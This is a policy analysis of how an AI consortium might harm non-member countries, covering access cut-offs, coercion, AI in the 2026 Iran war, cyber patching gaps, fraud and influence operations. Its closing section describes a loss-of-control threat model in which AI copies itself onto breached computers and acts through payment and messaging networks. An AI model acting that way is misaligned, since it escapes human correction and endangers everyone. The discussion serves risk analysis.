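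A consortium that licensed access country by country could avoid the accidental harm to its own citizens that limited the June order. Suppose it cut off a non-member of 50 million people that had come to depend on its models, and the country lost $10 billion, or $200 a person. Suppose the members lost $0.5 billion in profit, or about 65 cents for each of their 770 million people. The burden ratio would be about 300 for that country but only about 2 for non-members as a whole, because the other non-members would lose nothing directly. Their governments might still make concessions to avoid the same treatment.

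Members could also make access depend on loyalty. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department, reported by Reuters in August, about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Under the draft, governments couldn't belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target seems to be China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but the wording could also cover an independent project by middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter. A consortium with no serious competitor would be better able to enforce such a condition.

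### Which countries could retaliate

Some states can respond by withholding the machines, materials and memory needed to build AI chips, which come from a handful of countries. According to Brookings, the American industry buys lithography systems (which print circuits on silicon), optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend in almost every scenario that middle powers find a way to supply something AI developers need, and consider this most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Chatham House suggests that a country could use such a position without confrontation by offering its speciality to frontier AI companies in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute.

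This leverage didn't prevent the cut-off in June, when the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. One reason may be that the leverage takes effect slowly. Anthropic disabled its models within hours, but if the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they had. A shortage of new machines would reduce the supply of chips only months or years later. Supply-chain leverage is therefore better suited to deterring a long exclusion than a sudden one.

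Using this leverage would also cost Dutch and Japanese companies some of their best customers, and American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Countries that supply one part of the chain depend on others for the rest. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still restrict its compute. Brookings advises middle powers not to use their position to apply pressure at all, because open threats would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.

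Forethought's plan would put most of these suppliers inside the consortium. That would give them a say in decisions, but it would also leave outsiders without the countries best placed to retaliate on their behalf. Among the non-members, Taiwan would have strong leverage through its chip factories, though it depends on the United States for its security. China and the EU countries outside the consortium could restrict access to their large markets, and India could try to do the same.

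Most remaining non-members have little to withhold. Brazil and Indonesia are large markets, but the November licence rule still applied to them. Countries that export minerals could cause some disruption, but buyers can often find another mine or use up stocks. Kenya, Bangladesh, Honduras and Jamaica buy chips and models from abroad, supply nothing that chipmakers would find hard to replace, and buy too little for a large supplier to worry about losing them. The same is true of most countries in Africa, Central America and the Caribbean.

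For now, a cut-off would probably harm these countries less per person than it would harm Germany, because fewer of their offices and hospitals use frontier models. Their losses would grow if they came to rely on foreign AI for teaching, medical advice or tax collection, especially where too few trained people could do the work without it. They could limit the danger by keeping tested open-weight models in reserve and securing enough compute to run them, but the compute would have to come from the same few suppliers.

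## Coercion by states with far stronger AI

A country that relies on foreign AI may give in when its supplier threatens to cut it off. A state or group of states with far stronger AI than everyone else could also coerce countries that had never bought its models. The result would be strategic subordination, in which the weaker state remains formally independent and keeps its own government but can no longer refuse the stronger one's demands. These might include a military base, a mine, a piece of territory or a vote at the United Nations.

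Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that countries without frontier AI could drift into this position while growing richer. Europeans might have better and cheaper goods than today but produce little that the United States needs. If Washington then wanted land or a base from them, they would have almost nothing to bargain with.

Leicht argues that the American lead would grow because AI companies use their best models to build the next ones and spend their revenue on more chips. A lead of a few months matters little while a factory needs two years to start making a newly discovered material. It would matter much more if AI also sped up testing and manufacturing. Leicht thinks other countries could get some protection from work that models can't do alone, such as running drug trials and building production plants. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at such work, but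 the United States would have a reason to rebuild that capacity at home.

### When a government gives in

A government that receives an ultimatum has to compare the cost of complying, D, with the loss it would suffer if the stronger side carried out its threat, L. If p is the probability that the threat is real, and the government considers nothing else, it complies when

D < p × L

Suppose giving up mining rights would cost a country $20 billion, and being attacked for refusing would cost it $60 billion. If the government puts the chance of an attack at 20%, refusing has an expected cost of $12 billion, so it refuses. Autonomous weapons might allow the stronger state to attack without risking its soldiers, which makes the threat easier to believe. If the government then puts the chance of an attack at 50%, refusing has an expected cost of $30 billion, so it complies, although the threatened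 damage has not changed.

Authors who expect AI to make coercive threats common usually describe a sequence in which the leading economy outgrows the others, its government gains a large military and intelligence advantage, and refusing its demands becomes too dangerous for other states. Some of these steps need AI far more capable than today's.

| Step | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Growth that leaves other countries far behind | AI and robots that do nearly all work, far beyond today's |
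| Faster intelligence and targeting | Today's AI, which the United States used against Iran in 2026 |
| Quick, cheap defeat of a large country | Probably much better AI and many autonomous weapons |
| Disabling another state's nuclear weapons | AI and sensors far beyond today's |
| Demands on a small, dependent state | No advanced AI, since tariffs or a cut-off may be enough |

Coercion could therefore begin long before the sequence is complete. Leicht expects that the United States could respond with tariffs, less intelligence sharing and a halt to chip sales if its allies tried to build their own frontier model.

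### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how AI could change this. If machines could do both mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more machines, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates the idea with the equation

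Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

Y<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k determines how fast the economy grows. In the invented example below, k is 0.001, so a bloc with an output of 60 starts by growing 6% a year and one with an output of 40 starts at 4%.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
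| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc almost triples its output, but its share of the total falls from 40% to 2%. The equation can't hold for long, because it gives infinite output a few weeks later, but it shows how a country could lose its bargaining power without becoming poorer.

One objection is that the United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade with one another and grow faster. A bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The nine founders in Forethought's plan produce a little under half at market exchange rates, and adding the remaining EU countries would bring them above half.

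Forethought takes more seriously a second objection, that countries that are behind can copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, for example to German manufacturers, who would learn to make the new products. To prevent this, the American government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely attempt would come from an American-led bloc that extended today's chip controls. A consortium that had banned frontier training elsewhere and controlled trade in AI would already have much of what it needed for such an effort.

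A later Forethought essay on middle powers is more pessimistic. It expects American companies to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It gives 99% of world GDP as an example of the share the United States might then produce, without deriving the figure. By default, middle powers would be "left in the dust", but the essay also describes how they could avoid this. If several AI companies compete for foreign customers, much of the gain could go to the owners of factories, brands and expertise abroad.

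*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, simulated a leading and a following economy thousands of times. The model tracks gaps in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The two economies converged in only 20% to 24% of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and the speed of investment.

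These shares are a poor guide to probability. In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI quality made further progress faster, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, where any positive value means an explosion, so about five eighths of the runs assumed one from the start. Sytsma also stresses that a decisive economic lead doesn't by itself give a state the power to coerce others, which also depends on institutions, deterrence and political choices.

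### The first project as a world government

Some Forethought researchers think the first project to build AGI could quickly gain the power to coerce other states. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) assumes that developers can give AGI the goals they choose, so whoever governs the project would decide what the AGI works towards. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might have superintelligence before anyone else could respond. It could automate almost its whole economy, build an army rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop them from building superintelligence. Other governments would keep their power only if the project let them, so the project would be a world government in practice.

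MacAskill and Hadshar call these examples speculative and their conclusions about governance tentative. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether the project can continue without outside suppliers. Slower progress could let rivals catch up. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military capability and could defeat nuclear deterrents.

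A consortium would be harder for outsiders to stop than a company or a single state. A company's own government can take it over. If one state led, others could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until it shared the model. A consortium would have more military force and fewer potential enemies, and it could contain the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition of democracies, because they think it is less likely to become a dictatorship.

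They also argue that including everyone would add little. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. This argument concerns the variety of moral views among those who shape the long-term future. It gives Indonesians or Nigerians little reason to feel safe, since a coalition with varied moral views could still agree on a demand that served all its members at their expense.

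### The war between the United States and Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the best available test of whether superior military AI makes a weaker state comply. The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data to identify possible targets and suggest which unit should strike them. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

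Accounts differ on how much of this speed came from frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts, many of them older than chatbots, work together. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official said the strikes also involved xAI's model Grok. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that humans make all final decisions on targets, but he did not name the AI systems.

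AI can also let states use force with fewer people. CSIS cites an assessment of American exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

Yet Iran did not give in. Nearly nine months into the war, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces and that few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's midterm losses.

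This is good evidence against the idea that faster targeting alone makes states obey. It is weaker evidence about smaller countries, which might give in to a threat that Iran could withstand, or about AI that could disarm an opponent. Iran's side also had access to frontier AI. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's finding that an Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. A consortium that controlled access more tightly might deny its opponents that help.

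Much of the harm fell on civilians in the targeted country. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 to 175 people, depending on the count. American officials told reporters that the United States was responsible. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a base. It remains unclear whether AI contributed to the error.

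The war also harmed countries that depended on American technology but weren't fighting the United States. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding area at the White House's request. Governments without their own satellites lost a way to check what was happening. Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which also served civilian customers.

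Even the Pentagon had trouble depending on one supplier. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said replacing it on classified networks wasn't easy. The United States could turn to OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. NATO allies also use Maven, but most have no domestic company that could replace it. Gupta points out that Anthropic could challenge the government in an American court, while a foreign military customer would have no comparable protection.

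### How far nuclear weapons protect other states

A nuclear-armed state can resist extreme demands as long as some of its weapons would survive an attack and it could retaliate. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie researchers argue that AI probably won't remove this protection. Rodriguez, the interviewer, says AI could do so by disabling command networks or improving missile defences, among other ways, and that the first country with such abilities might gain "unprecedented coercive power". AI might also help an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles. But the attacker would have to succeed against almost every weapon at once, because a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities.

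*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues instead that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm its rivals. Nobody has shown such an ability, so deterrence seems likely to outlast moderate improvements in AI, but the effect of superintelligence is harder to judge. The danger could begin before anyone can disarm a rival, since the mere impression that an adversary can find a country's weapons might undermine deterrence (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

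Deterrence also leaves many people unprotected. Two of the founding members in Forethought's proposal, the United States and Britain, have nuclear weapons. So do seven states outside the consortium: China, India, Pakistan, Russia, France, North Korea and Israel. Those seven have about 3.4 billion people, but more than four billion others outside the consortium live in countries without nuclear weapons. Some of these countries have nuclear-armed allies, but many of those allies would be inside the consortium.

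Even a nuclear state can't credibly threaten to destroy cities over a tariff or a mining contract. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for the power to subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact. France or India could therefore be safe from invasion and still repeatedly lose such disputes to a state with far stronger AI.

### Why the burden ratio would be high

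Because members would choose whom to threaten, the target's burden ratio would almost automatically be high, as it is when members cut off a single country. Members would also receive whatever the target gave up. Suppose that members spend $1 billion preparing a threat, or about $1.30 for each of their 770 million people, and one country gives up mining rights worth $20 billion. But averaged over all non-members, the burden ratio is only about 2.

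But a successful threat costs little to repeat. If the same forces obtained similar concessions from 20 countries, the total loss would be $400 billion, and the ratio for all non-members would rise to about 40. Members would gain the same amount, so a government that considered only its own citizens would have no economic reason to stop.

The Iranian case shows how this calculation can fail. When the target refuses, members have to fight or back down, and they suffer military, economic and political harm. Threatened states might also turn to sabotage or war before the consortium became too strong. The ratio would be highest against countries too weak to refuse. Their losses would be hard to see, because a government that expects to lose may change its policy before anyone makes a demand, leaving no public threat to record.

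### Whether members would restrain one another

A consortium might still coerce less than a single dominant state would, because some members could object. MacAskill and Hadshar offer a simple model of a related danger, that the project's leaders make it autocratic. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting this, and n leaders would have to agree, the probability is

0.2<sup>n</sup>

That gives 20% for one leader, 4% for two and 0.16% for four. The model treats the leaders as independent, which is optimistic, since the same crisis or political movement could affect several countries at once. It is also little use for judging the risk to outsiders, because leaders who would never accept a dictator might readily agree to demand cheap minerals from a non-member.

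The number of leaders who must agree depends on the decision. Under the voting rules in Forethought's plan, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Setting the basic goals of the project's AI counts as a major decision and would need the support of six of the nine founders. So would the releases of model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) that Forethought proposes. Germany and the Netherlands might use their votes on these decisions to protect their EU neighbours, but they would have less reason to risk a quarrel with the United States over a country such as Bolivia. The United States could also threaten a country with its own tariffs or armed forces, which the consortium's rules wouldn't cover.

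Members could also become subordinate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) states that other countries would influence only a small number of decisions, while the United States would run the project from day to day. Outgrowth could also repeat inside the group. In an example from Forethought's earlier study, 100 people have equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. The United States already produces roughly 60% of the nine founders' combined output, so it would start with the majority it needed. Forethought suggests that a shared commitment to democracy might prevent this, but the smaller members would depend on that commitment holding.

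Forethought's plan includes two technical safeguards against an American takeover. Each founder's leaders could use a kill switch to shut down the project's data centres. If feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. A drawback of the kill switch is that members would lose their own AI along with the Americans'. American forces could also try to seize the half of the data centres on American soil or disable the switches there.

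Such safeguards would work best early. Sytsma tested what happens when the follower responds only after the leader's income has reached five times its own. Among runs that would otherwise have ended in a hundredfold gap, strong limits on the leader's chips and other hardware prevented this in 93% of those without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could impose some of those limits.

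## Cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation where defences are weaker

AI could harm people outside a consortium even if members never threatened them. Criminals, spies and propagandists already use AI models, and the damage they do depends partly on how well their victims can defend themselves. Members would affect that damage by deciding who gets a powerful model first, what safeguards it has and when the public can use it.

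Software flaws show why timing matters. Nearly all large programs contain mistakes that an intruder could exploit, and AI models have become good at finding them, which helps developers as well as attackers. If trusted defenders get a new model first, they have a head start until attackers obtain a model with similar abilities. Any system whose owner has not yet patched it, meaning installed the fix, is then open to attack. For any one flaw,

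exposure = time to patch − time until attackers catch up

Both times start on the day defenders get the model, and a result below zero means no exposure. In the invented example below, two countries' tax agencies use the same program.

| Invented figures | Well-staffed agency | Poorly staffed agency |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes a fix | Month 1 | Month 1 |
| Agency finishes installing it | Month 2 | Month 14 |
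| Attackers catch up | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Exposure | None | 6 months |

One agency has a team that tests and installs software updates every week. Another has two technicians for forty offices, and some of its computers are too old to run the updated software. Early access to an AI model that finds software flaws would do little for the second agency, because its technicians already know of more flaws than they can fix.

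The head start can also be shorter than the lag between models. When a developer announces a fix, attackers learn that older versions contain a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that developers therefore usually hold back the details for about 45 days after a fix comes out. The first agency can install the fix in that time, but the second needs much longer.

### Who got early access to Mythos

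The best real example of such a head start is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has shared Claude Mythos Preview since April 2026. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), it began with 12 named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the partners.

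The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about a month. Several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

Fixing the flaws was slower than finding them. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. They had fixed 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. These early figures exaggerate the problem, because many reports were only days or weeks old and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

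The June expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations. The new participants, in more than 15 countries, included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic did not name the countries in its announcement, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to identify the new participants.

The only list of countries comes from a person familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times. As quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, it has 14 countries, eight in Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) plus Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The list is incomplete, but it has no country in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia.

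The list also closely resembles the membership of Forethought's proposed consortium. Seven of the nine founders are on it, and in the other two, the United States and Britain, American companies and Britain's AI Security Institute already had the model. Together with those two, the listed countries have about 30% of the world's people, or 12% without India. The resemblance is only suggestive, because a private company chose these partners under its own commercial and security pressures. Still, it shows that a programme to protect widely used software can start with much the same countries as a consortium formed for geopolitical reasons.

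### The case for restricting access

A model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for an attacker. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. Each additional user would also have increased the chance that an attacker obtained the model or its findings. Anthropic therefore required new partners to meet its security standards and prioritised organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

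Evidence from later in the year gives this policy some support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, of illicit copying, involved Mythos or its publicly available relative, Fable. But criminals and spies did a great deal of damage with weaker models, so restricting the strongest ones addresses only part of the problem.

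The head start was also bound to be short. If the six-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity also applies to Mythos Preview, anyone would be able to download a comparable model by about November 2026. Agencies that take a year to install updates would still be exposed to flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in the spring.

Restricting access also leaves other governments poorly informed. Chatham House argues that most decision-makers lack the data, tools and contacts to prepare for an AI-driven cyber crisis. Europe did better than most at securing access. By early June, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after talks, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its cybersecurity model. Kenya and Brazil have much less to offer an American company in such talks.

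### How fixes made elsewhere protect everyone

Much of the world runs the same software, which is the strongest evidence against calling the patching gap an exported harm. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, users in Nairobi can install the new version as soon as users in New York. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that could have let criminals pass off a fake bank website as real. The developers have fixed it for everyone who updates. Most of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June also provide critical infrastructure to other countries.

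A non-member gets most of the benefit for shared software without access to the model, but it still has to install the fixes. Some of its most sensitive systems may not run on shared software. A national identity register or a land registry, for example, may run on code that a local contractor wrote ten years ago. No Glasswing partner has a reason to check that code, and the government may not have the staff to check it with a weaker model.

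Public agencies in rich countries can also be slow to install security updates. In 2017, malware disrupted hospitals across England and spread to more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Microsoft had published the fix about two months earlier, and England had a wealthy government and a national cyber agency, but many of its hospitals were still exposed.

### Intrusions and fraud in Africa

African governments are moving services online faster than they are learning to protect them. About 45 now run digital public services, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026). Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI throughout its operations and broke into a North African government's technology authority, taking more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half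 a million companies.

That theft was a sideline for the group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. None of the operations in the report relied on a technique that defenders had never seen. Installing updates promptly and strengthening login checks would therefore probably have helped many of the victims more than access to Mythos.

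Fraud affects many more people than espionage. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) is based on survey answers from 36 of the 49 African countries that INTERPOL contacted. Online scams were the most common type of case (17%), followed by financial fraud and identity theft (14%) and sexual extortion and online harassment (14%). According to the report, AI helped criminals commit 55% of the reported cybercrime. This figure is rough because it comes from police forces, many of which have few specialists who could tell whether a scammer had used AI.

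Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* reports that losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025. AI may account for part of this increase, but the growth of digital payments and better record-keeping may also have contributed.

Even so, Africa's recorded losses are tiny by American standards. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, or about $49 for each American. The African total for that year was about 13 cents for each of the continent's 1.5 billion people. Taken at face value, these figures put the burden ratio between Africans and Americans below 0.003, which would make cybercrime almost entirely an American problem.

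Adjusting for income and unreported losses changes that result a lot. If Africans have about a twentieth of the US median income, the formula that Prest and colleagues studied gives their losses a weight of about 66, which raises the ratio to about 0.2. African victims also never report many of their losses to the police. If the true African total were six times the recorded one and the American figure were complete, the weighted ratio would be about 1. Americans also fail to report many losses, so the true ratio is uncertain, but the evidence doesn't show that fraud hurts Africans more than Americans.

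Comparable figures for other regions are scarce. In a survey of 18 countries in Asia and the South Pacific, more than half said cybercrime made up over 30% of recorded crime, according to Digital Watch's *INTERPOL report warns of rising cybercrime across Asia-Pacific*. INTERPOL (2025) gives a similar share for West and East Africa. The Asia-Pacific survey ended in March 2025, before AI agents could do much of an intruder's work, so it is weak evidence of the effect of today's models.

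### Why poorer targets may become more attractive

Criminals have so far had good reason to concentrate on rich victims. Suppose a fraud takes a week of a skilled criminal's time, worth $3,000. The effort is worthwhile against a company likely to yield $200,000, but not against a small shop likely to yield $1,000. If AI cuts the cost to $300, the shop becomes a profitable target too.

Anthropic reports that some intruders went from first access to large-scale theft in two to three hours, and that single operators handled dozens of victims at once. It concludes that lower costs make previously marginal targets worth attacking. Many of those targets are households and small businesses in rich countries. But poor countries have a larger share of victims who were once too poor to be worth attacking, so a further fall in costs would probably raise the burden ratio.

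For now, criminals still make a lot of money from people in rich countries. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps aimed at Americans. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked to them and paid to continue the conversations.

Anthropic also describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them ran a service for searching several leaked French datasets, including about 400,000 telecoms records. They also broke into a French retail chain with the help of a stolen key to another organisation's AI account. Organisations that adopt AI early therefore give intruders something new to steal, and most early adopters are in rich countries.

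### How ready governments are to respond

In INTERPOL's 2025 African survey, 90% of countries said their capacity to investigate or prosecute cybercrime needed "significant improvement". According to INTERPOL's 2026 report, they lack certified investigators, up-to-date forensic tools and quick ways to get evidence from abroad. Several countries have set up specialist units and laboratories, but many have not. Even South Africa, one of the continent's richest countries, still lacks the national coordination centre that its government promised about ten years ago, according to the Institute for Security Studies.

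Countries that are poor or outside a likely consortium don't always have weak defences. The International Telecommunication Union's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* put Kenya, Rwanda, Bangladesh and India in the highest of its five tiers, alongside the United States and above Canada and New Zealand. But the index records whether a country has the right laws, agencies and training programmes, not how quickly its hospitals install updates. Kenya could have an excellent national strategy and still have too few people to carry it out.

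### Fake news and fake supporters

AI also makes it cheaper to run influence operations, which are covert campaigns to change people's political beliefs. Anthropic rates the reach of each operation it found on a scale from 1 (content that stayed within one community on one platform) to 6. The table shows six operations aimed at countries in Africa and Asia.

| Country targeted | Who ran the operation | What they produced | Reach |
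|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking operator tied to the Russian state | Daily radio and online news | 4 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, among others | A French advertising agency | 8,913 articles, 318 of them about the country | 2 |
| Kenya | A local operator | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Sudan | An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Posts from about 300 fake accounts, and testimony for the UN | 3 |
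| Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | Posts from about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Bangladesh | One person in a rural district | At least 1,500 invented headlines | 3 |

Most of this material reached few real people. The Central African operation reached more because it had a radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded in 2017. AI only helped the operator write more scripts. These are just the operations that Anthropic caught and chose to publish, so they can't show whether African countries suffer more of them than others. The same report describes Russian state media using Claude to attack Moldova's president before an election.

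The French agency's sites were publishing articles about Congo by September 2025, but people there could not officially use Claude until a year later (Mbaya, 2026, *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*). Many had bypassed the restriction. Blocking local users did not keep AI-written propaganda out, and it made it harder for Congolese journalists to use Claude to investigate that propaganda.

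In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks and can produce a file on any phone number. Its designer removed the step that required a court order. By Anthropic's account, Claude helped write the software, and a model on the agency's own computers produces the files, whereas the Institute for Security Studies writes that Claude was used to profile opposition figures. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which stopped further design work but left the system running.

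### How much AI can change people's minds

Most of these operations reached too few people to change many minds. A fake account that posts slogans rarely holds anyone's attention long enough to make a real argument, but a dating app or a popular chatbot can hold it for much longer.

If a third of a country's voters used a chatbot with a hidden slant and it changed one in a hundred of their votes, about 0.3% of all votes would change, which could decide only a very close election. If it changed one in ten of their votes, about 3% of all votes would change, enough to decide many elections. Anthropic's ratings measure only how far material spread, so they can't show which figure is more realistic.

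Voters who speak less widely used languages plausibly have less protection, though this is unproven. AI has made it much cheaper to work in an unfamiliar language. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria in the local dialect, and the French agency published in about 20 languages. The Bangladeshi operator wrote in Bengali for villagers who could barely read, and noted that "no one knows the news is fake". Fact-checkers and moderators who know a language well remain expensive, and companies have less reason to pay for them in markets that bring in little revenue.

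But Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, and Anthropic's own systems caught that operation. Anthropic learned of the one in the Central African Republic through a tip from investigators who track Wagner. Local knowledge may therefore matter more than language. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant comparable campaigns in several languages and measure how quickly the platforms removed them.

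### What a consortium would change

A consortium could make non-members safer from cyberattacks. If it stopped frontier training elsewhere and kept its own models from being stolen, attackers would take longer to catch up than in an uncoordinated race. In the tax agencies example, a delay from month 8 to month 20 would give even the poorly staffed agency time to finish patching.

The danger is that the consortium controls when the head start ends. Suppose members' agencies have all installed the fix by month 2, and the consortium wants to start selling a powerful model in month 4 with safeguards that criminals can get round. Members would face no extra risk from this flaw, but the poorly staffed agency would be exposed for ten months. Delaying the release until month 14 would protect that agency but cost members ten months of sales. If members counted only their own losses, they would release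 the model in month 4.

Some of the damage would reach members too. They also have hospitals and town councils that are slow to update their defences, and malicious software spreads across borders, as it did in 2017. Their companies buy services from firms in India, the Philippines and Kenya, and an intruder who breaks into a supplier can often reach its customers. One criminal group in Anthropic's report took data from about 200 organisations after breaking into a single software company. Members would therefore have a selfish reason to protect foreign firms that hold their data, but much less reason to protect a land registry in Malawi.

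Members' intelligence services might also want some software flaws to stay unfixed. A government that learns of a flaw can tell the developer or keep it secret for spying. A consortium with the only model able to find certain flaws would face that choice often. Secrecy would also leave members' own systems exposed, unless they could protect them without publishing a fix.

The same conflict could arise over influence operations. Anthropic has shut down operators linked to Russia, Iran, China and the United Arab Emirates, as well as private firms in France and Turkey. A government-controlled project that was the only supplier of frontier models would see even more of the world's misuse, but it might be slower to act when the user was a member state's intelligence service.

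## Harms that members could not keep outside

Some dangers would reach members too, which would give them a selfish reason to be careful. The clearest case is a loss of control over very advanced AI. By contrast, members could leave a land registry in Malawi open to attack and lose nothing. Pandemics and wars between major powers are harder to classify, because members might suffer much less or much more from them than other people do.

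### Losing control of the AI itself

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests in ways that people can no longer correct. Distance from the consortium would give little protection, because software can copy itself to any computer it can break into and can act through the networks that carry the world's payments and messages. *The Manhattan Trap* considers a superintelligence that could overwhelm the armed forces of a superpower. If its makers lost control of it, the Netherlands could resist it no better than Bolivia could. In the worst outcome, where everyone dies or loses any say over the future, the burden ratio would be 1.

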